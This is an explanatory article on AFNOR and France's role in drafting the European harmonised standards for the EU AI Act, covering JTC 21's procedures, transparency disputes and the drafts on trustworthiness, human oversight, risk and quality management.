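# AFNOR and the European Standards for the EU AI Act

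## The European request and how France takes part

AFNOR, the Association française de normalisation, is the French national standards body. It brings companies, researchers, public authorities and associations together to write voluntary technical standards, and it is the French member of CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. In June 2021, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, both made up of national bodies, set up a joint technical committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21. Its main task is now to write standards that support the EU's AI Act. French experts join JTC 21 through AFNOR, which casts the French vote on the committee's standards.

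The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest technical requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are either used in listed fields such as education, employment and critical infrastructure, or built into products that EU safety law already covers. Under the original timetable described by the European Commission, the duties for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the system. In 2026, in large part because the standards were late, an amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

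### From legal requirement to technical specification

The Act leaves much undefined. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, points to Article 9 in its report *Bias baked in* (2025). The article requires the risk that remains after mitigation to be "acceptable", but the Act gives no figure or test for this. A provider who wants to sell a recruitment tool in the EU has to work out what "acceptable" means, and so does the authority that inspects the tool.

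Harmonised standards are meant to close this gap. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards organisation writes at the European Commission's formal request, to support a particular EU law. It turns legal requirements into steps, tests and criteria that an engineer can follow. Using it is voluntary, but once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since authorities must then show that a system falls short. Each cited standard will carry an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements, so a provider can see which requirements the presumption covers.

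Harmonised standards carry unusual weight for privately written texts. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024, in the *Public.Resource.Org* case, that they form part of EU law. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU institutions, describes following such standards as sometimes the only way to demonstrate compliance. However, a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, even if the text is finished.

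### The two requests

The Commission has asked for AI standards twice. The first request was the decision of 22 May 2023, which the online catalogue iTeh Standards lists as *M/593*. It came more than a year before the Act became law, so CEN and CENELEC started work from a bill that was still changing. The second request, M/613, is decision C(2025) 3871 of 23 June 2025. Both ask for specifications on the same ten subjects, which correspond to Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act as follows.

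| Subject of the request | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Risk management systems | 9 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 |
| Record keeping through logging | 12 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 |
| Human oversight | 14 |
| Accuracy | 15 |
| Robustness | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 |
| Quality management, including post-market monitoring | 17 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 |

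Article 11, on technical documentation, falls within the range but has no subject of its own.

M/613 legally replaces M/593, though some people who work with these texts consider it an amendment. Article 4 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repeals the 2023 decision, and the Commission explains in the preamble that the changes were extensive enough to call for repeal and replacement. It is easy to see why people disagree, since the Commission's draft of January 2025 was titled *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), the catalogue entry iTeh Standards' *M/613* still labels the new request "Amd 1 to M/593", and the Commission later told the Ombudsman that it had issued "an amended version". The list of standards to be written stays the same, so the experts writing them had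 to restart very little.

The 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025 and was to expire on 28 February 2026, according to its authentic German text, the European Commission's *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023). They missed the deadline, having reported significant delays to the Commission in September 2024 and told Euronews in April 2025 that the work would probably run into 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, 2025). The 2025 decision gives the new deadline as 31 August 2025, barely two months after its adoption, which is almost certainly a slip for 2026. The Commission replaced the request to allow more time and asked for progress reports every three months, and JTC 21's own slides, in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give August 2026. The decision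 has at least one other slip of this kind, a reference to a 2019 decision where the 2023 one must be meant.

The Commission's request, M/613, expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first postponed high-risk duties begin. If standards are still missing by then, the Commission may have to extend it again.

### How a standard comes about, and where a national body can act

A standard starts as a proposal, which AFNOR or any other national body can submit to JTC 21. The proposal gives a subject and a scope, sometimes with a first draft of the text, and the committee's members decide whether to take it on. A single country has the most influence over what a standard covers at this stage.

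The project then goes to one of JTC 21's five working groups. A project leader is responsible for the draft, and the group's convenor chairs the meetings and looks for consensus. The experts come from national bodies but represent only themselves and their employers, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Kris Shrishak, who took part for years while at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told the group that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy to submit, whether a French industrial group or an American software company, can therefore frame the text and have considerable influence before anyone votes.

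When the working draft is mature, it goes to enquiry, a public consultation that national standards bodies run in their own countries. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), stakeholders in a member country may comment even if they do not belong to its national body. AFNOR collects the French comments, settles a national position and votes on the draft. The JTC 21 secretariat has asked national bodies to make sure that their comments are of high quality and reflect a national consensus, which suggests that some comments fell short.

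The working group then resolves the comments in a series of meetings. Only the national bodies take part in the formal vote that follows. Exceptional measures that CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025 allow some AI drafts to skip this vote after a successful enquiry. CEN and CENELEC then ratify and publish the standard, and AFNOR issues it in France with the prefix NF EN.

The standards bodies then hand the text to the Commission, whose AI Office assesses it in-house with support from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. In a reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission listed some of its criteria: the standard should fit EU law without reinterpreting it, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and rely on reproducible tests. After the assessment, the Commission can cite the standard or decline to. It ran a trial assessment in February 2025, when about a dozen officials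 reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards related to one another.

AFNOR has no formal role in that assessment. After a standard is cited, the French government, like that of any member state, can object if it thinks the standard falls short of the law, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Commission officials are also present much earlier. Seven are registered with JTC 21 as non-voting observers and advisers, and the Commission maintains that they do not draft. Even so, a working group is likely to listen when the future assessor says what will pass, and a French expert's idea may reach the final text in a form that Commission officials prompted.

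"France influenced the standard" can thus mean several things. Four degrees of contribution are worth keeping apart:

- Proposing a project: AFNOR, or an expert acting through it, brings the subject to JTC 21 and defines the initial scope.
- Leading a project: a French expert is the project leader and answers for the draft.
- Drafting or commenting: French experts write passages, attend meetings or send in comments, some of which the group accepts.
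- Voting: AFNOR approves, rejects or abstains at the enquiry or the formal vote.

Being high on this list does not guarantee success. The group can rewrite a standard that a national body proposed, and a well-argued comment can change a clause that the project leader wanted to keep. The list is mostly useful for weighing evidence. Organisations tend to announce proposals and project leaders, but the origin of a sentence in a draft rarely becomes known, and a yes vote shows only that AFNOR found the result acceptable.

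### AFNOR's committee, money and strategy

France agrees its position in a mirror committee, a national committee that follows a European one and nominates experts. The French committee is called the Commission de normalisation Intelligence artificielle, according to *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with JTC 21 experts. Other countries have equivalents. Luxembourg's standards body, ILNAS, advertises its own committee in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) as privileged access to both JTC 21 and the international AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

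Membership usually costs money, and a company may join the national body of every country where it has a branch. A "French expert" is therefore an expert AFNOR appointed, who may well work for an American or German firm. Gornet found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggle to find the time and money to take part.

The French state has tried to address this with public money. One of its Grands Défis, a series of programmes for breakthrough technologies, aimed to make AI-based systems secure, certifiable and reliable. According to Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA*, the technical work went to a consortium called Confiance.ai and the standards work to AFNOR. Hub France IA, an association of French AI organisations, wrote the document after holding workshops with AFNOR. AFNOR's tasks were to define a national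 strategy for AI standards, to draw in smaller firms and researchers, and to increase French capacity to promote standards "d'intérêt pour la France" (of interest to France). The state was therefore openly paying AFNOR to seek influence. The same document credits France with European projects on a catalogue of risks and on the characteristics of trustworthy AI, the second of which became the trustworthiness proposal in JTC 21's working group 4. This is good evidence that the French proposed and carried projects, but weaker evidence that they were shaping the outcome, since it comes from a partner of AFNOR that was trying to recruit participants.

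AFNOR also drew up a strategic roadmap that set priorities for AI standards. Hub France IA dates its publication to March 2021, while other accounts give 2022. The earlier date comes from a document close to AFNOR, but that document also dates the Commission's 2023 request to April, when the decision is from 22 May, so the roadmap's year remains uncertain. In either case, France had chosen its priorities before the Commission made its formal request and fixed its ten subjects.

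The current national policy is the *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030*, which a national coordination committee for standards prepared with AFNOR's involvement. In the preface, Sébastien Martin, the minister delegate for industry, argues that whoever writes the standards shapes the markets. A short passage on AI calls for France to take an active part in JTC 21 and the international committee so that it can influence the drafting. France also wants to bring European ethical principles into international standards and take the lead on including sustainability. According to the strategy, requirements on transparency, risk management and fundamental rights should make compliance easier for companies and French AI products more competitive.

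These last two aims can conflict, because a demanding standard protects people but also costs French start-ups money, and the strategy does not explain which should take priority. France wants to be able to produce a strategic standard in under twelve months by 2030, and the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC have allowed it to test a fast-track format that it calls "normes éclair" (lightning standards). The strategy also warns that many of the country's active experts are close to retirement.

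The strategy counts AI among the fields in which France plays a steering role internationally, but others hold several of the main posts in JTC 21. The secretary works at Danish Standards. The chair in early 2025 was Sebastian Hallensleben. Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms, convenes working group 2, which writes the standards on risk and quality management.

### Patrick Bezombes and the plan of the standards

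Patrick Bezombes has been France's most prominent office-holder in JTC 21. He has served as its vice-chair and as convenor of working group 1, the Strategic Advisory Group. The group deals with matters that concern the whole committee. It hosts a forum on technical coherence and a task group on inclusiveness chaired by a representative of the trade union confederation.

The advisory group's work under Bezombes included an architecture, or plan of how the standards fit together. A provider of a high-risk system has to satisfy all the requirements at once, and ten separately written documents could easily overlap, contradict each other or define the same word differently. Slides for the Council of the European Union show that by September 2025 the programme had five foundational standards: a trustworthiness framework, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.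 More specific standards supplement these, on topics including datasets, bias and computer vision. Human oversight, accuracy and robustness have no foundational standards of their own, so anyone looking for the French contribution on them has to look in other documents.

Such a plan was needed because the Commission's February 2025 review faulted the drafts on this point. A related technical report, prCEN/CLC/TR 18347, is also in preparation. Technical reports provide information but contain no requirements, so following one cannot give a provider a presumption of conformity. The report can still affect how drafters divide the work and how companies interpret the resulting standards.

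These posts are limited evidence of French influence. A vice-chair or convenor helps decide what the committee discusses and in what order, and can nudge a group towards agreement, but is expected to be impartial and does not speak for AFNOR. Holding one of these roles is separate from the four degrees of contribution and does not prove any of them. For example, StandICT.eu's entry for the draft standard on bias, *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, lists Bezombes, with France as the country, as an involved fellow in the role of convenor. The entry documents a chairing role and support from StandICT.eu, the EU-backed programme that funds European standards experts, but does not show that Bezombes wrote or led the standard. It is unclear whether Bezombes still held the posts in JTC 21 at the end of 2026, or who chaired AFNOR's AI committee by then.

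### The dispute over who sits on JTC 21

There is no public list of JTC 21's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to assemble one from LinkedIn profiles and other online traces, and found 143 people who claimed to take part. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Academia and think tanks accounted for 16% and civil society for 9%. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made the same point and turned out to have the same line manager. If this is common, a commenter's national delegation is a poor guide to whose interests the comment serves.

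In January 2025 the Commission replied to the campaign group's questions. It said of the standards bodies that it "is not responsible for the content they produce" or for how they produce it, and that it can only review finished drafts and decide whether to endorse them (European Commission, 2025). In July 2025 the group complained to the Ombudsman, asking for the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings to be made public, and for a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and remarked that the Commission's answer was hard to reconcile with the case law, which requires it to monitor this work in detail.

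The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It now accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting, but still maintained that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. It refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, because a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that make AI systems. It argued that drafts and minutes could stay confidential because only cited standards are part of EU law and disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

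In a note attached to that reply, CEN and CENELEC cited their rule that working documents should not leave the bodies involved, and said that outsiders can see a draft during the public enquiry. They added that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI, with a website and a newsletter of about 500 subscribers.

The European Commission described the committee's make-up by citing a survey that the inclusiveness task group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This contradicts the campaign group's count, but neither figure is reliable. The campaign group counted people who advertise their role online, which consultants have good reason to do. The survey result depends on who answered, and a consultant could plausibly tick "independent". The survey also asked about nationality, but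 its results are on an internal platform. That platform records which national body appointed each expert, so CEN and CENELEC could quickly count the French delegation, but the Commission's reply doesn't include that figure.

The confidentiality rule is narrower than the complaint suggests. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the code of conduct as committing participants not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation. In the fuller wording the Commission supplied, this applies when someone uses information from outside the official minutes without prior consent. Experts may describe their own part, and many do. Much of what is publicly known about French contributions comes from these descriptions, by people and organisations with an interest in looking influential.

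In April 2026, Anjinho wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Commission had clarified its oversight but that access to agendas, minutes and the list of participants remained unresolved. In the Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, Anjinho found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews their work in substance and is trying to involve more of civil society. Anjinho still urged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies open up their procedures, and attached suggestions.

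## The trustworthiness framework and human oversight

Trustworthiness is the broadest concept JTC 21 has tried to standardise, and probably the one where French involvement began earliest. The work seems to have started with a new work item proposal (NWIP) for a standard, which BSI, the British standards body, put online for comment as *NWIP trustworthiness characterisation*. The page is undated but cites a version of the draft AI Act from 15 July 2022, so the proposal is later than that.

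### Characteristics, criteria and observables

The proposal was for a single scheme that providers in any sector could use. It had three levels:

- Characteristics are the qualities that together make an AI system trustworthy. The list was to be short and the same for everyone.
- Criteria break each characteristic down. The provider picks the ones that matter in its context, which includes the system's users, its stage of life and the conditions it is designed to work in.
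- Observables are things an assessor can check or measure to decide whether the system meets a criterion. The standard would list some for each criterion and refer to existing standards.

Providers would have to justify their choice of criteria, and could borrow assessment methods from standards for their own sector.

Suppose a company sells a tool that advises a welfare office on whether to suspend someone's benefit. The characteristic is human oversight. BSI's page does not name it, but it falls within the articles of the draft Act that the proposal was meant to match. Possible criteria are that a caseworker can understand why the tool flagged a file, that the caseworker can reject the advice before payments stop, and that an operator can halt the system within seconds. The company picks the first two and argues that the third is irrelevant because a suspension does not take effect for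 days. A maker of crane software could not dismiss the third criterion on those grounds. For observables, an assessor could check that the payment system refuses any suspension without a caseworker's recorded decision, and count how many planted errors caseworkers catch in a batch of files.

The result of that last test depends on the caseworkers as much as on the tool. The proposal excluded measurable aspects of organisations and processes unless they affected the product's trustworthiness, but with human oversight they nearly always affect it.

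### Was the proposal French?

The evidence is circumstantial. Hub France IA mentions two French-led projects, on trustworthy AI and on a catalogue of risks, which match JTC 21's trustworthiness project and its early checklist of AI risks in subject and period. The JTC 21 projects also have consecutive numbers, JT021008 and JT021009, as one would expect if the same country had submitted both at about the same time.

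France very likely proposed the standard, but it is unknown who wrote the proposal. BSI's page does not mention France or an author, and Hub France IA gives no title or number for the French projects.

### From one framework to three parts

By March 2024 the project was called the "AI trustworthiness framework", and DIN, the German standards body, lists it under that title. Its scope included general requirements for all sectors and "a method to contextualize those to specific stakeholders, domains or applications". This method is close to the proposal's idea of choosing criteria by context, and is the best sign that the framework grew out of the proposal.

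JTC 21 then declined to develop the standards on trustworthiness and risk management jointly with ISO/IEC "due to the specificities of the European context", as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported in September 2024. Joint development would have given countries outside Europe a say in a text meant to support EU law and reduced the weight of AFNOR's vote.

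Working group 4, which deals with foundational and societal aspects, sent national experts a working draft of the trustworthiness framework on 12 November 2024 and gave them until 10 December to comment. According to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), the draft set high-level requirements and served as an entry point to more detailed standards on accuracy, data, logging and cybersecurity.

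In 2025 the group split the framework, now numbered prEN 18229, into two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. The new scopes, which ETUC's November 2025 issue quotes, list "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance". They omit the earlier term "high-level" and the method for adapting requirements to context, which was the most distinctive idea in what may have been a French proposal.

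ETUC's February 2026 issue reports that the group finished Part 1 in January 2026 and submitted it to the European Commission. The group then split the standard again. In March the Serbian standards body, ISS, registered a single Part 3 covering transparency and human oversight (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), and by July ILNAS listed three separate parts. The Commission may have asked for the split after seeing the draft, or the group may have wanted to send the finished parts to enquiry sooner.

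| Part | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development in July 2026, exact stage unclear |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Enquiry, with German comments due by 7 October 2026 |

It is unclear what happened to the draft on accuracy and robustness. The group reviewed the last objections to it on 30 January 2026 and planned to send it to the Commission, but by July a part on transparency had its number. The ILNAS list has no other part on the topic, but it names only 17 of the 35 projects under way, so the draft may well continue under another number.

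The catalogue entry for the logging part gives a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027. That is three months after the Commission's request expires and about six months before the first high-risk duties begin. If the enquiry succeeds, the committee may skip the formal vote, which could bring the date forward.

### What the drafts add to Articles 12 and 13

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* reproduces the opening pages of the draft standard on logging, which make this duty more precise. The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that fails to happen, such as a sensor reading that never arrives. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct how the system was working and check that it stayed within its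 intended purpose.

Logging requirements depend on the danger. The provider compares the features of each hazardous situation it has identified with a table, which attaches extra requirements to some features. If a harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider has to keep the logs for as long as it takes to identify the harm and attribute it.

The draft also builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, although JTC 21 refused to develop the framework jointly. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, writes that the international text supplies the technical specification and the European one fits it to the law. Adam Leon Smith has an insider's view, since JTC 21's 2024 project list names Smith as editor of the logging standard.

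Article 13 covers transparency towards deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must be able to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must give them instructions covering matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. The public abstract of the transparency part adds only that the document is for providers in any sector.

### What the draft on human oversight adds

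Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the oversight measures should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or leave them to the deployer. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output and override it, while staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

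DIN sells the draft for about €105 but publishes the table of contents for free in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The headings show what the drafters added to the article, though not how strict the clauses are.

The draft's biggest addition is its treatment of time. It has clauses on identifying risk scenarios, on the "reaction timeframe", and on cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. It then distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert, and review after the fact. In the welfare example, reviewing suspensions at the end of the month would come too late for someone who has already missed a rent payment. A clause on "overload and conflict" appears to cover overseers who have more to watch than they can handle.

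The Act calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, and the draft adds a clause on testing for it. Other clauses in the draft cover training material and tools that help people interpret the system's output.

The disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition functions each have their own requirements. For the welfare tool, these could mean ignoring a recommendation, replacing it with the caseworker's own decision, restoring a benefit that has already stopped, and shutting the tool down without interrupting anyone's payments.

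The draft also limits how much risk can remain when the provider leaves oversight to the deployer. Without such a limit, a provider could write "a human should check the results" in the manual and treat that as sufficient. The deployer's duties under Article 26, listed in guidance from VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, include carrying out the oversight measures and suspending use if risks arise. For biometric identification, the draft calls for a technical block on unreviewed matches and ways to keep the reviewers independent of each other.

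French experts may have written whole clauses of these standards, but there is no public evidence of it. The one written contribution on human oversight that ETUC mentioned in September 2024 came from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies.

### Who held which role

The organisation chart in Hilding and Fischer's *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (2024) lists Laurence Devillers, a French computer scientist, as convenor of working group 4 in May 2024. Enrico Panai seems to have taken over later. StandICT.eu's *Enrico Panai* describes him as a convenor and as an AI and data ethicist at Sardus France, and links him to standards on nudging and on the skills of AI ethicists, both of which belong to this group. It is unclear when the change happened and whether Panai still held the post at the end of 2026.

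The project leader, Piercosma Bisconti, came from Italy. JTC 21's August 2024 list names him as the framework's editor, and StandICT.eu's *Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi* describes him as an AI ethics researcher who co-founded DEXAI. France probably proposed the framework and provided the group's convenors, while an Italian expert was responsible for the text.

Patrick Bezombes is also linked to all three parts. StandICT.eu's entry on human oversight in the *AI trustworthiness framework* lists both Bezombes and Panai as "convenor". Its entries on logging and transparency list Bezombes as "convenor" and Bisconti as "chair". These labels probably come from the experts' general profiles, since Bezombes convened a different working group. As with the draft on bias, they are evidence of some involvement but not of authorship.

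AFNOR may also run the group's secretariat. Hilding and Fischer of Danish Standards say that their organisation ran the secretariats of three of the five working groups, and that BSI and AFNOR ran the other two. AFNOR's was most likely working group 1 or 4, as both had French convenors.

### Two projects outside the request

French experts also led two projects in working group 4 that JTC 21's 2024 list places outside the scope of the Commission's request and gives lower priority. Neither is therefore meant to give a presumption of conformity.

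Juliette Fropier's project is about measuring the environmental impact of AI systems. JTC 21 approved it as a European standard in 2025. The technical board of CEN and CENELEC then postponed all new proposals unrelated to the request until the requested standards had completed their enquiries. Fropier's project appears to be the prEN 18287 that ILNAS listed in July 2026.

Panai's project deals with AI-enhanced nudging, the use of AI to steer people's choices. Unlike the framework, it became an international project, ISO/IEC 25029, with plans for a European and an Indian editor. According to JTC 21's list, this needed a new proposal "to remove European references". That requirement helps explain why the committee refused joint development for the framework, which has to track EU law article by article.

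### Can a provider choose its own criteria?

Letting context decide the criteria makes sense for a standard that has to cover both welfare offices and cranes, but it also lets providers choose the tests they have to pass. If the welfare company left out any criterion on how long caseworkers have for each file, its tool could pass every check while staff approved a suspension every twenty seconds. The company would have a written justification, and an inspector would have to argue about relevance instead of measuring something. This fits badly with a legal presumption and with the Commission's own demand for reproducible tests.

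Bisconti's project descriptions on StandICT.eu contain the fullest defence of a horizontal framework, one that applies across sectors. Bisconti argues that small companies struggle to collect requirements from many standards, and that a common entry point would save them money and reduce their need for legal advice. The framework would also turn Articles 12 to 15 into "concrete, auditable technical requirements" and give all the bodies that assess AI systems the same criteria. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* adds that more detailed standards would cover each subject in depth.

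This is a good argument for common requirements, but it doesn't settle how much freedom a provider should have within them. The descriptions also come from a funding programme, where applicants have an incentive to stress the benefits. The single entry point has since become three documents, with accuracy and robustness covered elsewhere.

The table in the logging draft is a better approach. The provider still judges its own system, but it has to answer set questions about the hazard, and its answers determine what it must do. An authority that thinks a harm is irreversible can dispute the provider's answer on the facts.

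Human oversight is harder to treat this way because the test is partly of a person. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) explains that checklists are simple but may not show whether oversight works, while experiments with real users are expensive and their results depend on the setting. Much therefore depends on the draft's clause on testing for automation bias. If the clause sets the method and a pass mark, two assessors could test the welfare tool and reach the same verdict, but letting the provider design the test would bring back the discretion in the original proposal.

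## Risk management, quality management and data governance

The draft standard on logging builds on the hazardous situations that a provider has identified as part of risk management. Article 9 of the AI Act requires a provider to identify and reduce the harm its system could do. Article 17, on quality management, covers how a company assigns responsibility, how its staff test and document their work, and what they do when something goes wrong. Article 10, on data governance, covers the data that the provider uses to train, validate and test the system.

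A hypothetical company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. It trained the tool on ten years of its clients' hiring decisions, and the tool learned to mark down applicants with career gaps, many of them women who took parental leave. Data governance should catch the pattern in the old decisions. Risk management should establish how the pattern affects applicants and what the company has to change. Quality management should make someone responsible for both checks and ensure that staff repeat them whenever they retrain the tool.

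These subjects overlap because Article 17 requires a quality management system to include risk management and data management, but JTC 21 has separate documents for them. The table gives the latest known stage of each document, mostly from ILNAS's July 2026 list, and any publicly known French role.

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage | Public French role |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | None known |
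| Technical report, not yet numbered | Checklist for managing AI risks | Under development, July 2026 | Probably a French-led project at the start |
| Technical report, not yet numbered | Impact assessment for fundamental rights | Under development, July 2026 | Project leader listed under France |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 | None known |
| CEN/CLC/TR 18115 | Data governance and quality | Published in 2024 | None known |
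| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Under development, July 2026 | None known |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Under development, July 2026 | Patrick Bezombes listed as "convenor" |

### What the draft on risk requires

The enquiry draft of prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), treats risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. The provider first sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then describes the system's purpose and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, estimates the risks and compares them with its criteria. After reducing the risks and testing the result, it evaluates the remaining risks individually and together. The provider continues this work after the sale and keeps the records in a risk management file.

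For the recruitment tool, the hazard is the learned penalty for career gaps. If a client sets the tool to show recruiters only the top 50 of 400 applicants, the penalty could push a qualified woman returning from parental leave below the cutoff. The harm is that she loses a fair chance at the job. The draft covers both intentional and unintentional misuse, so the company also has to consider a client who rejects everyone below the cutoff without a human reviewing their applications.

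The draft has a clause on the order in which to choose remedies. Article 9 of the Act puts design changes first, then protective measures, then information and training for deployers. The company would therefore have to try retraining the tool without the penalty before relying on a warning in the manual.

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the acceptable level, so providers largely define what "acceptable" means in Article 9. One company might tolerate a gap of two percentage points between the shortlisting rates of men and women, another might tolerate a gap of ten, and both could follow the process correctly. A single figure for every kind of AI system would make little sense, so some freedom is unavoidable. How much freedom providers have depends on the clauses about establishing the criteria and on how far an authority can challenge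 a provider's reasons. An annex on objective evidence suggests that the drafters expect more than a bare assertion.

Much of the method comes from medical devices. The draft takes its definition of a risk management file from EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for such devices, and its definition of risk management from an international guide for the same field. The method suits physical injuries, which people usually notice and report. An applicant rarely finds out why a tool ranked them low, so the company can infer little from a shortage of complaints about how often the tool harms applicants. A risk that is small on average across all applicants may also be large for mothers. The draft has an annex on setting acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but this type of annex only gives information and adds no requirements.

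The draft excludes risk to the organisation itself. For the recruitment company, this would be the risk of a fine or of losing a client. The company could reduce that risk by buying insurance or making the client liable by contract, but neither helps the applicant. The draft covers ISO 31000, the general standard that organisations use to manage their own risks, only in an informative annex. Damage to property or the environment counts when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

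The draft took longer than planned. In December 2025, ETUC reported that working group 2 was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text and aimed to finish that month. The enquiry draft is dated May 2026, and it is unclear how national bodies voted on it.

It also has unresolved inconsistencies of the kind that the Commission criticised in its trial assessment. Its only binding reference is to Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework, but it uses the old title, which still includes transparency and human oversight. The quality management draft of October 2025 refers readers to Annex F of the risk standard for more on fundamental rights, but by May 2026 the risk standard had no such annex.

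### The French part in the work on risk

The technical report that ILNAS lists as "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management" is very likely the French-led catalogue of risks that Hub France IA mentions. According to ETUC, working group 2 planned to start a "Risk Catalogue" project in 2026, using earlier contributions that it had set aside so that it could finish the risk standard sooner. A French project that began in JTC 21's early days, was put on hold and was then revived would fit both accounts. No public source confirms this, and it is unclear who leads the project now.

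A catalogue would help a small provider that has never done a risk analysis. The recruitment company might not think of career gaps by itself but would recognise the problem in a list. The risk standard already has an annex with examples of hazards and harms, some of which may come from the French material. Because the catalogue is a technical report, it cannot give a presumption of conformity.

The clearest French role is in the report on fundamental rights, whose project leader, Violeta Mezeklieva, is listed under France. This does not show that AFNOR proposed the report or that the French delegation wrote it. Working group 4 is responsible for the report, which had no number in July 2026. Its subject is close to that of Article 27 of the Act, which requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. A public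 employment agency would have to do this for the recruitment tool, but an ordinary warehouse company would not. The Commission's request does not cover Article 27, so this report cannot give a presumption of conformity either.

SaferAI, a Paris-based non-profit that works on AI risk management, is another possible French contributor. ETUC reports that SaferAI representatives attended JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 as part of their national delegations. SaferAI's location suggests they were in AFNOR's delegation, but ETUC does not name the country or connect SaferAI to prEN 18228.

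In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of working group 2. The Commission answered in August that the responsible department held no documents showing affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

### What the quality standard covers

EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the whole procedure. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in this standard means compliance with the Act's obligations for providers. By this definition, a recruitment tool that predicts job performance very accurately would still be of poor quality if its provider had no procedure for reporting serious incidents.

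The October 2025 draft, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, covers the AI system from first design to monitoring after the sale. It has clauses on staff competence, testing, data, suppliers, changes to the system and incidents. One clause deals with risks to the functioning of the quality system, such as the departure of the only person who understands the training data, and another deals with risks from the product. An annex describes how to consult affected people about their fundamental rights, which for the recruitment company could mean talking to job seekers or a trade union.

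ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, already existed when the project began. Smith reports that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act. One difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation select from a list of controls, while a standard for the Act may not leave the provider arbitrary choices. JTC 21 is also adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but a certificate for it would not give the recruitment company a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

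### From proposal to enquiry

JTC 21 approved the proposal for its own quality standard in October 2024. According to ETUC, working group 2 agreed unanimously on a draft on 14 October 2025. Any French experts taking part therefore did not oppose it. During the enquiry, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, national bodies could vote and comment, and JTC 21's 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment.

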